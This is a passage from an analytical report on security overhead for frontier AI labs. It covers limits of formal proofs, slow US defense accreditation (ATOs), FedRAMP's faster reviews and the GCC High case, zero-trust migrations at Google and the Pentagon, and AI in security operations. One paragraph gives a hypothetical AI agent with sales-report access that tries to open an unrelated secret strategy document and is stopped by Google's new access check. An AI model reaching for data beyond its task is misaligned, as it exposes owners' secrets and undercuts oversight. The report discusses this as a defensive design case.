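A proof shows only that a program matches its specification, so a mistake in the specification can leave a security hole in proved software. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, report in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as AI makes proofs cheaper, the bottleneck is moving to specifications and models. The Standard Mail Guard had a specification problem in the 1990s. To move messages between classification levels, its mail software had to bypass the separation that LOCK's mathematicians had verified. Smith writes that this made the formal analysis irrelevant until later releases included a specification of how the guard should work.

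Users also have to trust the proof assistant. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very effective at finding flaws in Lean's proof checker. Lean's developers responded to flaws found in August 2026 by adding four more checkers, one of which Claude had proved consistent under close human supervision. A single command now rechecks a proof with all of them. This extra assurance takes little time, since the verified checker can check Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, still advises readers to run further tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it.

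Hardware is harder to verify than software. The original seL4 proof assumed that the processor, the startup code and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, worked correctly. Potts and colleagues report that later proofs covered the machine code, which removed the need to trust the compiler, but still relied on a model of the processor. A processor flaw such as Meltdown or Spectre can leak secrets even when the software meets its specification.

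A lab can benefit from proving only part of its software. Klein describes a system in which seL4 isolates copies of Linux with about a million lines of code each, so that the system's security depends on the kernel and one trusted component of about 2,000 lines. A lab could similarly focus on proving the small program that controls what leaves its protected network. But the proof wouldn't stop an employee from taking a bribe to approve a transfer, or an intruder from carrying a disk out of the building. The lab would still need background checks, guards and secure rooms, which AI-written proofs don't make cheaper.

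## Audits and programme reports: defense accreditation

Even mathematically proved software needs an authorization to operate (ATO) before it can run on a US government network. Frontier labs that sell to the armed forces already have to go through this process. The US military has decades of experience with such approvals, so if practice shortens security delays, the effect should be visible here.

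### From application to approval

Federal agencies grant ATOs under NIST's Risk Management Framework (RMF), which the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) applies to military systems. An authorizing official, often a general or a civilian of similar rank, makes the decision. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), follows a hypothetical military program through each stage as it tries to buy a swarm of commercial drones.

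| Stage | What the program has to do | Common cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Before the RMF | Find an authorizing official with the right powers and enough time | No directory, long backlogs |
| Prepare | Learn that official's rules and get the forms | Restricted websites, unwritten rules |
| Categorize | Decide how sensitive the system's information is | Ambiguous definitions |
| Select | Choose controls from a catalog of over 1,000 | Officials differ on which ones matter |
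| Implement | Put the controls in place and collect evidence | Staff copy evidence by hand |
| Assess | Have an assessor check the controls | Assessors don't know the technology |
| Authorize | Wait for the official's decision | Long queues, missing documents |
| Monitor | Keep checking the system and report changes | Too few staff, little automation |

Much of the delay comes before the first formal step. No directory shows which official is responsible for what, and the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, each covering an area such as aircraft, finance or space. A system that monitors buildings on an air base might fall under the official for civil engineering, the one for security forces, or both. Even the right official may have no time, and at least one program at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, faced a backlog of more than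 a year.

Program staff then have to find out what their official wants. Some officials keep their forms on websites that outsiders can't open, and some mark even blank templates as sensitive. Carroll cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which approval took up to 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for logins or website access, and respondents blamed unclear or inaccessible expectations for the approvals that took over a year.

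Unclear rules also lead programs to buy security they may not need. Sensitive but unclassified data falls under impact level 4 or, if the system counts as a "national security system", the more expensive level 5. It's often unclear whether a site used only for developing software counts as one. Moving from level 4 to level 5 midway is so disruptive that most programs build to level 5 from the start. A clearer definition would save some programs money without weakening any required protection.

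The assessment can be fairly short. In Carroll's example, the assessor sets aside one or two weeks for it, but it takes about a month because the engineers have to explain unfamiliar AI software. The application then spends months in the official's queue, comes back because a document is missing, and joins the queue again.

*Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025) estimates that the whole process takes roughly 6 to 18 months, although some cases take 24. Student researchers conducted 17 interviews with Navy and Air Force personnel and mapped a typical approval. It includes 17 tasks that staff must complete in sequence in the department's compliance database, which take anywhere from a few weeks to more than six months. A system needs a new authorization every three years or after a major change, but renewal is usually easier if staff have kept the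 documents up to date.

Incentives make the delays worse. An authorizing official answers for a breach but not for a late system, so asking for another document is safer for the official than approving, while other people bear the consequences. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who blamed software for civilian deaths and said that critical fixes had been waiting for an ATO. An Amazon Web Services employee said that lengthy approvals kept the company from offering more secure designs in its government clouds. Both accounts fit Nevo's warning that security delays can hold back security.

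### Why nobody knows how long approval takes

Carroll searched public and internal government records for data on approval times and found no benchmark for the whole process or any stage of it. The study therefore relies on government documents, academic papers, congressional testimony, news reports and the experiences of officials, program managers and contractors. Such evidence is more useful for identifying causes of delay than for measuring them.

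Published accreditation times are hard to compare because people start counting at different points. Suppose a program signs a contract on January 1, the contractor receives clear requirements on July 1, a complete application reaches the approving official the following January 1, and the official approves it on March 1. The program manager counts 14 months, the contractor eight and the official two. If the official later takes half as long, the program manager's figure will fall by only 7 percent.

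According to Carroll, nearly all claims of dramatic speed-ups, such as an "ATO in a day" or a "90-day authorization", come from programs that had already done the start-up work. Their staff knew their authorizing official, had their logins, understood the paperwork and had built automated checks. For a first-time applicant, Carroll estimates that the early stages, up to the selection of controls, take a disproportionate share of the time. Carroll bases this estimate on practitioners' reports and calls it illustrative.

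If Carroll is right, practice makes approval faster, but mostly for the organization that has practiced. A lab can't easily acquire another company's relationship with an official. It could hire people who know the process, but they would still have to learn each new official's unwritten rules. Atouife and Jenkins described the same "local" learning in construction. Because the learning is local, a lab has little reason to wait for approvals to get faster.

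### Faster updates

The Pentagon has changed its approval procedure about once a decade. It introduced DITSCAP in 1997, replaced it with DIACAP in 2007, and replaced DIACAP with the RMF in 2014. Each change makes some of the staff's experience obsolete. Continuous monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014, but Carroll finds that agencies still rarely achieve it. Most officials issue approvals for one to three years and review the system when the approval expires.

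Two Air Force reforms did speed up approval. In 2018 Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, set up a continuous ATO, under which the official approves the process for making and testing software instead of each version. The following year the Air Force introduced a "fast-track" ATO for applications on cloud systems that it had already secured. Developers, security experts and assessors work together in short, intensive periods, with less paperwork and more realistic testing. Porchia and Finkenstadt report approvals in as little as five weeks.

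Fast approvals often depend on a platform, a shared computing environment that officials have already assessed. At TRANSCOM, the command that moves US troops and supplies, applications inherit about 80 percent of their security controls from such a platform. If 400 controls apply, the application's developers handle only about 80. This saves work because nobody needs to inspect the same firewall for every program behind it, but TRANSCOM's platform had to go through the full traditional approval process.

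Continuous authorization removes much of the remaining delay for updates. A developer uploads new code to a central store, where automated tools look for known weaknesses and check it against security rules. Code that passes can go into use without another decision by the official, who monitors the system's condition on a dashboard. Under a traditional ATO, the same developer might wait months for a review of a significant change, or install it without review and argue later that it wasn't significant.

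None of this helps with an initial approval, because the official must first be satisfied with the development process, the monitoring and the people responsible for both. The U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) requires a program to have an ATO before moving to a continuous one. Department-wide criteria from the same year also require continuous monitoring, active defense against intruders and automated security checks during development. A program therefore does more work at the start in exchange for shorter waits later.

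The exchange could suit a frontier lab, whose researchers change their code constantly. A lab that automated the code testing and signing described in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues could avoid much of the friction. It's less clear how much security the method provides. Porchia and Finkenstadt leave a comparison of traditional, fast-track and continuous approvals to future researchers, so the claim that the method protects equally well rests mainly on the argument that checking every change is better than checking every three years.

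### Why officials repeat one another's work

Reciprocity should be the easiest way to reduce overhead, since one assessment could serve many agencies. The 2022 RMF instruction gave guidance on reciprocity, but a year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had only partly created a reciprocity process.

Carroll describes how attempts to reuse an assessment usually fail. An Army official who wants to reuse an Air Force assessment first has to learn that it exists, but nobody can search across the databases that hold these records. An Air Force official must then approve access manually. The documents are in an unfamiliar format, emphasize different controls and may not show which protections come from a shared platform. The Army official gains little by accepting them and could be blamed if something goes wrong.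 Program offices often give up and resort to what Carroll calls "replication with extra steps", preparing a new application from the old documents.

Some of the caution is justified. An ATO covers a piece of software and the people and procedures around it, and a program that is safe on a guarded base may be unsafe on a laptop in the field. Reciprocity works best for parts that don't change between users, such as a data center's locks or a cloud company's encryption. Systems that handle the most sensitive intelligence also need approval from the intelligence agencies, which have their own rules.

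Policymakers have tried to change officials' incentives. A 2024 Pentagon handbook told officials to refer disputes about reciprocity to the department's chief information officer, and the defense act for fiscal 2025 called for a policy requiring them to accept security analysis that another part of the military has authorized. Carroll would go further and let a valid military ATO count throughout the armed forces for defined types of system, with exceptions for high-risk ones such as nuclear command. This would save much repeated work, but each original assessment would matter more, because any flaw it missed would spread with the approval.

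### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting CIO, said in 2025 that she was "blowing up" the RMF. That September, the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The department criticized the RMF for relying on static checklists and manual work, and promised automation, continuous monitoring, reciprocity and more attention to the controls that matter most.

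The new construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. The DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* includes a chart matching them to the existing RMF steps. Design, for example, covers the prepare, categorize and select steps, while onboard covers authorization. The DoD CIO's online policy library still listed the RMF instruction after the department began using its new name. So far, the change looks more like a different way of carrying out the RMF than a replacement for it.

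Section 1521 of the defense act for fiscal 2026 sets mandatory timelines for authorizing officials and provides for appeals, written reasons for delays and regular reports to Congress. Carroll considers it the only reform that directly changes officials' incentives. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) specifies that the timelines apply to cloud-hosted platforms, services and applications, so they may not cover drones or a lab's own isolated data center.

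The timelines may also miss the slowest part of the process, because they apply only to officials' work. A new applicant can lose months looking for an official and learning the rules. Officials under pressure could also meet deadlines by returning more applications as incomplete. The reports to Congress would be more useful if they recorded the time from a program's first request as well as from its completed application.

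*NDAA 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Venable, reports that the department had 180 days from December 18, 2025 to issue guidance on faster cloud approvals, which made it due in mid-June 2026. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway* quotes Kirsten Davies, Arrington's successor, saying the department was "already moving out" on an overhaul centered on reciprocity. But in August 2026 Carroll still thought it was too early to judge whether the construct worked or whether the timelines would change officials' behavior. Carroll expects the construct to help most with standard cloud applications and to offer little to new commercial suppliers.

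### FedRAMP's five weeks

The civilian government has a better record on speed. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), begun in 2011, assesses unclassified cloud services once so that many agencies can use them. Under the statute published on GovInfo, agencies still issue their own authorizations to operate (ATOs) based on a FedRAMP authorization, and an agency that finds the security documents deficient must record why.

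In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, announced that the time to authorize a service had fallen from an average of over a year to about five weeks. By July FedRAMP had approved 114 services in fiscal 2025, more than twice as many as in all of the previous year. FedRAMP (2025) put the total at 118 in a blog post, probably because it included four approvals from a new pilot scheme.

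According to the blog post, the five weeks cover only FedRAMP's own review of services that an agency has already authorized. By then the company has found an agency to sponsor it, hired an outside assessor and passed the agency's review. GAO auditors found in 2024 that agencies were reluctant to act as sponsors because of the cost. A company that spends a year on these earlier stages would still wait about 13 months in total.

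Most of the time saved was probably time spent waiting in a queue. In mid-2024 FedRAMP had a backlog of more than 75 services and had been approving fewer than 50 a year, so a new service could expect to wait about 18 months. A year later the backlog was under 15 and FedRAMP had approved over 100 services in six months, which implies a wait of about four weeks. These estimates fit the announced times well, but they don't show whether reviewers spent fewer hours on each service, or whether they checked it as carefully.

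The record total also came partly from old applications. Companies submitted only 69 new packages by the older route that fiscal year, so at least 45 of the approvals must have gone to services already in the backlog. Clearing the backlog is useful, but it raises the number of approvals only until the backlog is gone.

GSA credited FedRAMP 20x, an attempt to automate approval, for the improvement. The first four services completed its pilot in July 2025, less than four months after its launch, and were all approved at the "Low" security level. The other approvals that year used the older route, so automated assessment can't directly explain most of the faster reviews.

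Under 20x, companies supply evidence that software can read and check, whereas older applications consist largely of written descriptions. NIST has developed a common format for such evidence, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). A conventional application might describe in a PDF how a company keeps its software up to date. With OSCAL, the company's tools can report the current software versions as structured data that any agency's tools can read. The evidence can also stay current after approval.

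Carroll wants the military to adopt OSCAL, and argues that using AI to translate between the different forms officials use would introduce errors. One practitioner reported that AI already drafts explanations of how a system meets each control. That could save many hours, but a fluent explanation may be wrong, and an assessor who also relies on AI may not notice. Data taken from the running system are a better basis for faster approval, at least for controls that a computer can test.

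According to Carroll, the automated route still covered only unclassified cloud services by August 2026. The nonprofit news organization ProPublica reported that FedRAMP was boasting of record numbers of authorizations with roughly two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, its smallest in a decade. The authorization totals cover both routes, so they don't show how much automation contributed. Former staff told ProPublica that FedRAMP had become little more than a rubber stamp.

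### GCC High: a slow approval with weak assurance

The same investigation found that slow reviews can fail too. GCC High is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020 after an outside assessment, and it reached FedRAMP that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. Microsoft said this was too difficult for the whole product, so the reviewers agreed to start with email, but they never got the detail they wanted even for that.

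FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, after 18 technical meetings and 480 hours of work, equivalent to 12 weeks of full-time work for one person, spread over about three and a half years. Microsoft and the Justice Department objected, and in 2024 a new director restarted the review with a different team. That team finished reviewing only two of the product's many services. It found fundamental problems, including in how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

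FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. Agencies could use the product during the review, and by then several depended on it. The team wrote in its summary that refusing authorization would affect those agencies and that approval with continued oversight was a "better value". The approval came in fiscal 2025, so it presumably counts toward that year's record total.

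Microsoft disputes much of this account. It told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation", fixed problems where possible and since met FedRAMP's conditions, and that it never received the team's harshest conclusions. John Bergin, who represented the company in the talks, said its diagrams always fell short because no standard existed for drawing them. Military contractors made a similar complaint to Carroll. But FedRAMP reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail, which suggests the request was reasonable.

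GSA, responding for FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High but said the program had undergone "significant reforms" since 2020 and now had stronger oversight. A former reviewer claimed that Kratos, one of Microsoft's outside assessors, had privately admitted it could not get enough information for a proper assessment. Kratos denied this. Microsoft had hired and paid Kratos, as FedRAMP's rules provide, so Kratos had a commercial reason to keep Microsoft satisfied.

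The investigation establishes only that FedRAMP's reviewers couldn't tell whether GCC High was secure, not that it is insecure. The reviewers missed at least one important fact: engineers in China helped to maintain Microsoft's government systems, including GCC High, although the Justice Department barred non-citizens from such work. Justice officials learned of this in 2025 from ProPublica's reporting. Microsoft conceded that its written security plan had left out the arrangement, but said it had told Justice officials about it before 2020. It has since ended the practice.

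### When a faster approval is a worse one

The length of a review is a poor measure of its quality. FedRAMP spent almost five years reviewing GCC High without getting the information it wanted, while an automated tool can check a software version in seconds. Faster approval is evidence of learning if reviewers still ask the same questions and refuse approval when they don't get answers. Approvals on shared platforms can meet this standard because someone has already checked the inherited controls. A shorter queue can also be evidence of learning if the reviewers who cleared it were as thorough as before.

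FedRAMP's faster reviews are harder to classify because its task has changed. In 2024 the White House wanted it to be an expert program that could validate companies' security claims. GSA now says FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. The change may be sensible, but it moves work to the agencies, whose time isn't counted in the five weeks. Agencies may not do that work well. GAO examined four of them and found that they had fully implemented three key cloud security practices on only three of eight systems.

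Sometimes the government openly removes a check. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended its plan to require outside certification of contractors under CMMC but kept self-assessments (Wakeman 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Contractors will save money while the suspension lasts, as small companies did when regulators exempted them from Section 404 audits.

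Better data could settle many of these doubts. Agencies could publish how many hours reviewers spend on each system, how much of it they examine and how often they refuse approval. They could also plant known flaws in test systems and compare how many the old and new methods find. If reviewers found as many flaws in five weeks as in a year, the time saved would be a real reduction in overhead.

Until someone runs such a test, a frontier lab should expect its first approval to be slow. The SL5 Task Force's target for activating level 5 is three to six months, but the military typically needs 6 to 18 months to approve far less demanding systems. A lab that needed government approval could meet the target only if, before deciding to activate level 5, it had found its authorizing official, agreed on the requirements and had most of its controls assessed.

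## Deployment data and surveys: zero-trust adoption

Zero trust has a longer deployment record than most measures a level 4 or 5 lab would need. Google started moving its staff to it in 2010, and the US military aims to finish the main part of its migration by September 2027. Their records are more informative about time and disruption than about money.

### The steps of a migration

Zero trust checks every request, so an organization must know a great deal about its users, devices and data before software can grant or refuse access.

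The work starts with an inventory of devices. Google had to combine more than 15 sources of data because no single one fully described a laptop. In *BeyondCorp*, Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016) explain that one system might store a computer's serial number, another the serial number of its hard drive, and another only the fingerprint of its security certificate. Software had to work out which records belonged to the same machine, and a repair that moved parts between two laptops could cause it to make mistakes.

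The organization then unifies identity, so that all its systems share one identity for each person and can check which device that person is using. Next it segments the network into small zones, so that an intruder who takes over one computer can't easily reach the rest. It labels its data by sensitivity, so that access rules can be stricter for a weapon design than for a lunch menu. Finally, it automates access decisions. Google's software, for example, can reduce a laptop's access if the laptop misses a security update.

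Each step includes some work that the organization does once and some that it has to keep doing.

| Step | Mostly one-time work | Recurring work |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory users and devices | Connecting the data sources | Correcting records, adding new equipment |
| Unify identity | Merging directories, issuing certificates | Renewing certificates, handling staff changes |
| Segment the network | Finding and adapting incompatible programs | Reviewing rules and exceptions |
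| Label data | Agreeing on labels, marking old files | Marking new files, fixing errors |
| Automate decisions | Building the system that applies the rules | Updating rules, explaining refusals |

The recurring work can be so large that it is practical only with automation. Google's inventory typically took in about three million changes a day. *BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that the company's access gateway refused about 12 million web requests a day, although many of these presumably came from software rather than people. Even an experienced engineer could need several minutes to find out why the gateway had refused a request. At three minutes each, explaining a single day's refusals would have taken 600,000 hours, so Google built a website that told employees what had gone wrong and how to fix it.

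### BeyondCorp, by Google's own account

Google's BeyondCorp project began in 2010, according to *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* (Saltonstall, 2017). Employees outside the office had been using a VPN, an encrypted connection into the company's trusted network, and Google wanted them to be able to work from anywhere without one.

Google took years to introduce the new way of connecting devices to its network, and several more passed before the inventory could control what each device was allowed to reach. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes how engineers avoided breaking people's work in the meantime. They installed a simulator on employees' computers that recorded any traffic the new network would block. If a computer produced no such traffic, an automatic process moved it to the new network. Otherwise, engineers adapted the program responsible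 or gave the user an exception. Once Google had put its web applications behind the new gateway, the process moved more than half of the company's computers within a year.

Google believes the change made its staff more productive. Remote employees no longer had to start a VPN to use web applications, and Peck and colleagues write that by their "rough estimates" the gains easily outweighed the cost of the project. If so, this part of Google's security had negative overhead, because the new control was less of a nuisance than the one it replaced. But they don't publish figures for either, and Google was already selling cloud services based on the project.

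The support figures are better evidence. BeyondCorp initially caused 0.8 percent of the problems that Google's technical support staff handled. By 2017 the share had fallen to 0.3 percent, even though the project covered more people and riskier work. Peck and colleagues credit better documentation, training, error messages and rollout methods. This looks like learning, and it reduced friction, not just spending. But many people with the most difficult programs still had exceptions, so their problems weren't yet in the count.

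*BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) reports that incompatible programs made the later stages of Google's migration take disproportionate effort, and it identifies the last 20 percent as the difficult part. Some programs couldn't present a certificate, and others used old protocols that the gateway didn't support. Google let full-time employees grant themselves exceptions from a list of known problems. After the early success, managers lost interest, the remaining work was underfunded, and the team shut down the system that had been finding incompatible programs. The number of people with exceptions kept growing.

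When offices closed during the COVID-19 pandemic, many of these teams switched to the VPN as a compromise. Google still used the VPN for some specialized work in 2023, 13 years after the project began.

Google moved the easy computers first, so the last ones took more effort. Wright's law would have predicted the opposite because it assumes similar units. An organization that forecasts the effort of a whole migration from its first half will therefore probably underestimate it. The difficult cases included teams that needed very fast connections, since a gateway can slow traffic down. Researchers who move large datasets and model weights have similar needs, so some of a frontier lab's most important work might be among the hard cases.

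### The Pentagon's 2027 deadline

The Pentagon's zero-trust strategy, released in November 2022, lists 152 activities. The department aims to complete 91 of them, which it calls the "target level", by the end of September 2027. By February 2025, its 58 components had completed 14 percent of the target-level activities, according to *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (Lopez, 2025). That took 27 months, and to finish the rest in the remaining 31, the components would have to work more than five times as fast.

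Planning and purchasing come first, and many activities may finish close together, so the low percentage is less discouraging than it sounds. Defense One's *Pentagon preps for end-of-year, zero trust blitz* quotes Randy Resnick, who led the effort, saying in September 2025 that the office had been telling components it was "time to buy". Resnick expected them to need all of the remaining two years to receive equipment, build infrastructure, write policies and move users and data. The percentage is also based on the number of activities, not the effort each one takes, so it doesn't show how much work remains.

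The deadline was still in force in November 2026. By then the 14 percent figure was well out of date, and the state of the identity work was a better indicator of the department's difficulties. In early 2025, Gary Kipe, the zero-trust office's chief of staff, had named identity and data labeling as the two main gaps. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance* reported that Kipe expected the department to have both by the end of September 2025, leaving two years to develop them further.

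In November 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the military's shared network, was still asking companies to propose a prototype for a new identity system. DISA has to provide the system by September 2027. Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, lists the problems with the existing one. User records are spread over separate directories, and the software that lets people reach systems outside their own service causes "severe latency". Older access rules can't account for changes in a user's circumstances. DISA has to fix these problems without unplanned interruptions to the military systems that depend on the identity system.

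Data labeling is slow for a similar reason. A component can buy a firewall by itself, but labels work only if everyone who shares the data agrees on what they mean. For the Pentagon, that includes civilian agencies, intelligence agencies and foreign allies. Data owners then have to apply the labels, and the department lacked automated tools for this in early 2025. The need for agreement between organizations has also delayed reciprocity in accreditation, and more mature practices at one organization do little to remove that need.

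### From office computers to weapons

The 2022 strategy focused on ordinary information technology. Congress had also required policies for weapons and for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators. In April 2025 the DoD Inspector General (2025) found these policies unfinished. The zero-trust office wanted to identify workable solutions before writing the policies.

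Resnick planned to include operational technology in a second version of the Pentagon's zero trust strategy, due by January 2026. In December 2025 Resnick moved the expected date to around March, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025). SC Media's *Updated Pentagon zero trust strategy release imminent* reports that the plan also covered weapons, internet-connected devices and critical infrastructure. A year later, defense leaders were still working out how to secure old hardware, according to Bernstein's *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (2026).

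Zero trust is hard to apply to old or simple equipment, which may be unable to hold a certificate or run security software. Google treated some of its internet-connected devices as exceptions for this reason. The department can't easily exempt a weapon, so engineers may have to put additional hardware in front of it or replace its computers. Each device will probably cost much more to secure than a laptop, and the work will almost certainly continue long after 2027. Even if the department completes all 91 activities on time, its zero-trust spending may not fall.

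### An assessment in five minutes

AI can already make it much faster to estimate how far a system has progressed toward zero trust. An Army software center built a tool called AI Flow that does this using the results of security tests already done for the system's accreditation. One AI agent checks whether the system complies with each requirement. If it doesn't, a second agent identifies the gap and explains which policies and documents apply.

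The Army tried the AI tool on the system it uses to manage food supplies. Hochenberg (2026) reports in *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* that the tool was 89 percent accurate and finished in about five minutes, compared with a week for a human expert. That is about 480 times as fast, assuming a 40-hour week.

The real saving is smaller. If the accuracy figure refers to the 91 target-level activities, the AI misjudged about ten of them, and an expert would have to review the results to find out which. The team had also spent five months matching the activities to thousands of requirements in the accreditation rules. Even if only one person had done that work, the Army would have to save a week on each of about 22 systems to recover the time. It has far more systems than that, so the tool could still be worthwhile. But the pilot covered only one food-management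 system, and the tool only finds the gaps. The pilot didn't measure the work of closing them, which takes most of the money and time.

### What surveys can show

Surveys of zero-trust adoption are easy to misread because an organization can claim adoption with little more than a plan. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) counts 20 of 24 major Pentagon business IT programs (83 percent) as implementing zero trust, based on a questionnaire sent in early 2025. At about the same time, the Pentagon's own office put the completed share of target-level activities at 14 percent. The two figures cover different parts of the department and also measure different things, since a program can truthfully report that it is implementing zero trust years before it finishes.

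GAO used a stricter test for civilian agencies and examined their plans itself. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that only five of 22 agencies had fully addressed the selected federal guidance as of August 2026. Officials at the others cited reasons that included a lack of staff and money. GAO told several departments, including Agriculture, Education and Energy, to do more to identify the people and other actors using their systems, which is part of the inventory that a migration starts with. These results show that many agencies are still struggling with basic preparation, but not how many have finished migrating, because an agency with a weak plan may still have installed good technology.

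Spending on zero trust is harder to measure than progress. *Pentagon seeks $14.5 billion for cyber spending including zero trust* (Demarest, 2024) reports a budget request that combines zero trust with the department's other cyber work. Even a separate figure would be hard to interpret, because it could include things the Pentagon would need anyway, such as a system for managing identities. The accounts for classified security had the same problem with ordinary computer security.

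### Studies paid for by vendors

Vendors of zero-trust products often publish studies claiming a high return on investment. In a common design, the vendor pays a consulting firm to interview a few customers who use the product and combine their answers into a hypothetical typical company. The firm then adds up that company's savings on old software, staff time and security breaches, and compares the total with the product's price.

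Customers who agree to an interview are likely to be satisfied, and nobody interviews those who abandoned the project. There is usually no comparison group, so the product gets credit for improvements that would have happened anyway. A study may also value time savings at full salary. If a faster login saves each employee five minutes a day, the employer still pays the same wages and may get little extra work.

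The estimate for avoided breaches can determine the result. Suppose a product costs $300,000 a year and a breach would cost its buyer $10 million. If the product lowers the yearly chance of a breach from 10 percent to 5 percent, it saves an expected $500,000, for a return of 67 percent. If it lowers the chance only to 8 percent, it saves an expected $200,000, and the buyer loses a third of what it spent. Interviews with a handful of customers can't distinguish between these cases, since most customers would have no breach in a given year either way.

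Claims by government users can have similar faults. GovCIO Media & Research's *War Department Advances Zero Trust to Meet 2027 Deadline* (2026) quotes Dave Raley, a Marine Corps official, as saying that engineers once waited 12 to 18 months for a security review of their code and can now get approval in 15 minutes. Raley credited zero trust, but automated, continuous authorization probably explains much of the speedup, and the 15-minute figure excludes setup time.

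### Do later adopters pay less?

Later adopters can buy much of what Google had to invent. Google designed its own certificate system, access gateway, traffic simulator and VPN replacement. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) notes that by 2019 Google and other companies were selling products that made it easier to start. The Pentagon likewise wants a commercial product for its new identity system. It can also reuse its own designs, such as DISA's Thunderdome, which passed 152 zero-trust exercises in April 2025, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Pentagon’s 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms*.

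A finished design still needs people who can run it. Paul Stanton, DISA's director, told a conference in November 2026 that operating a zero-trust network was "non-trivial". *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization* (Harper, 2026) reports his view that a military command couldn't use such a complex system properly without training. He also called for standard designs throughout the military, because automatic changes are dangerous on a network where nobody can predict their effects.

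Much of the remaining work is specific to each organization. No product comes with an accurate list of the buyer's laptops or of the old programs that will stop working. Google had an unusual advantage because it already preferred web applications, which were the easiest to move. An older company with hundreds of desktop programs could buy better tools than Google had and still face a harder migration. Later adopters therefore probably pay less for technology, but they may save little on the migration. A firm estimate would require comparing the costs of similar organizations that moved at different times.

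A frontier lab is in a better position than most late adopters because it is young and has few old systems. Waiting could erode that advantage. Gonçalves and colleagues warn that people and programs come to depend on broad network access when they have it. A lab that grows for five more years on an open network might get cheaper products, but it would have many more programs to adapt.

### Replacement or addition?

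Zero trust can replace older controls. Google moved most employees' computers off its trusted network and made VPN access temporary. If someone used the VPN for 45 days without needing it, the system warned them and removed their access about a month later. Replacing the older controls saves money and reduces friction, but only after the new ones work for nearly everyone. Until then, the organization has to run both systems, which Google did for more than a decade.

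The Pentagon is keeping more of its old defenses. Stanton wants commanders to be able to share data quickly within their own areas, but data moving from there into the wider secret network will still pass through a security checkpoint. A lab aiming for level 4 or 5 would probably also keep its isolated networks and guarded buildings when it adds zero trust, because high-assurance security relies on independent layers.

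Google is now adding another layer, which checks individual actions on individual pieces of data. BeyondCorp decides whether a person may use an application, and it assumes that people work at human speed. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) calls BeyondCorp's assumptions "no longer sufficient". AI agents can read far more data than their users could, often with all of their users' permissions, and attackers use AI to work faster.

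In one of Valente and Zalewski's examples, an AI agent that may read sales reports tries to open a secret strategy document. Both the agent and its user pass the BeyondCorp check. The new check detects that the document is unrelated to the user's job, and prompts the user to confirm the request and get approval from the team that owns the document. People and attackers had changed how they use computers, so Google's engineers had to strengthen a control that had worked well for years. The Pentagon may have to do the same. In *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*, Bernstein (2026) reports that experts described zero trust as a moving target after a reported breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's shared cloud platform.

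The additional checks needn't slow people down in proportion to their number. Google prepares much of the information in advance so that each decision is quick. Valente and Zalewski hope the software will eventually let users skip some security steps when the risk is low. Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) report in *Going Beyond Zero* that early versions detect misuse better, but give no measurements of the cost or the effect on employees' work.

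## Experiments and field trials: AI in security operations

The Army piloted its zero-trust assessment tool on one system. Researchers have tested AI more rigorously in security operations, where several randomized trials compare analysts with and without AI help.

### The work of a security team

Detection software produces alerts day and night, and most turn out to be harmless. Analysts in a security operations center triage the alerts, deciding which deserve attention. They then investigate the suspicious ones and respond to real intrusions, for example by disconnecting a computer. Other staff look for flaws in the organization's software and patch them.

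Much security operations work is clerical. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a university security operations center where two of the researchers worked as analysts. They spent much of each shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting for results, and only a small fraction of the time judging whether alerts were real intrusions.

| Step | What AI can now do | What people still mostly do |
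|---|---|---|
| Triage alerts | Gather evidence, suggest a verdict, close harmless reports | Check suspected threats |
| Investigate | Search logs, draft a report | Judge incomplete evidence |
| Respond | Recommend actions, carry out some of them | Approve disruptive actions |
| Find flaws | Scan large programs, show how to trigger a flaw | Confirm findings and rank them |
| Patch flaws | Write and test a fix | Review, release and install it |

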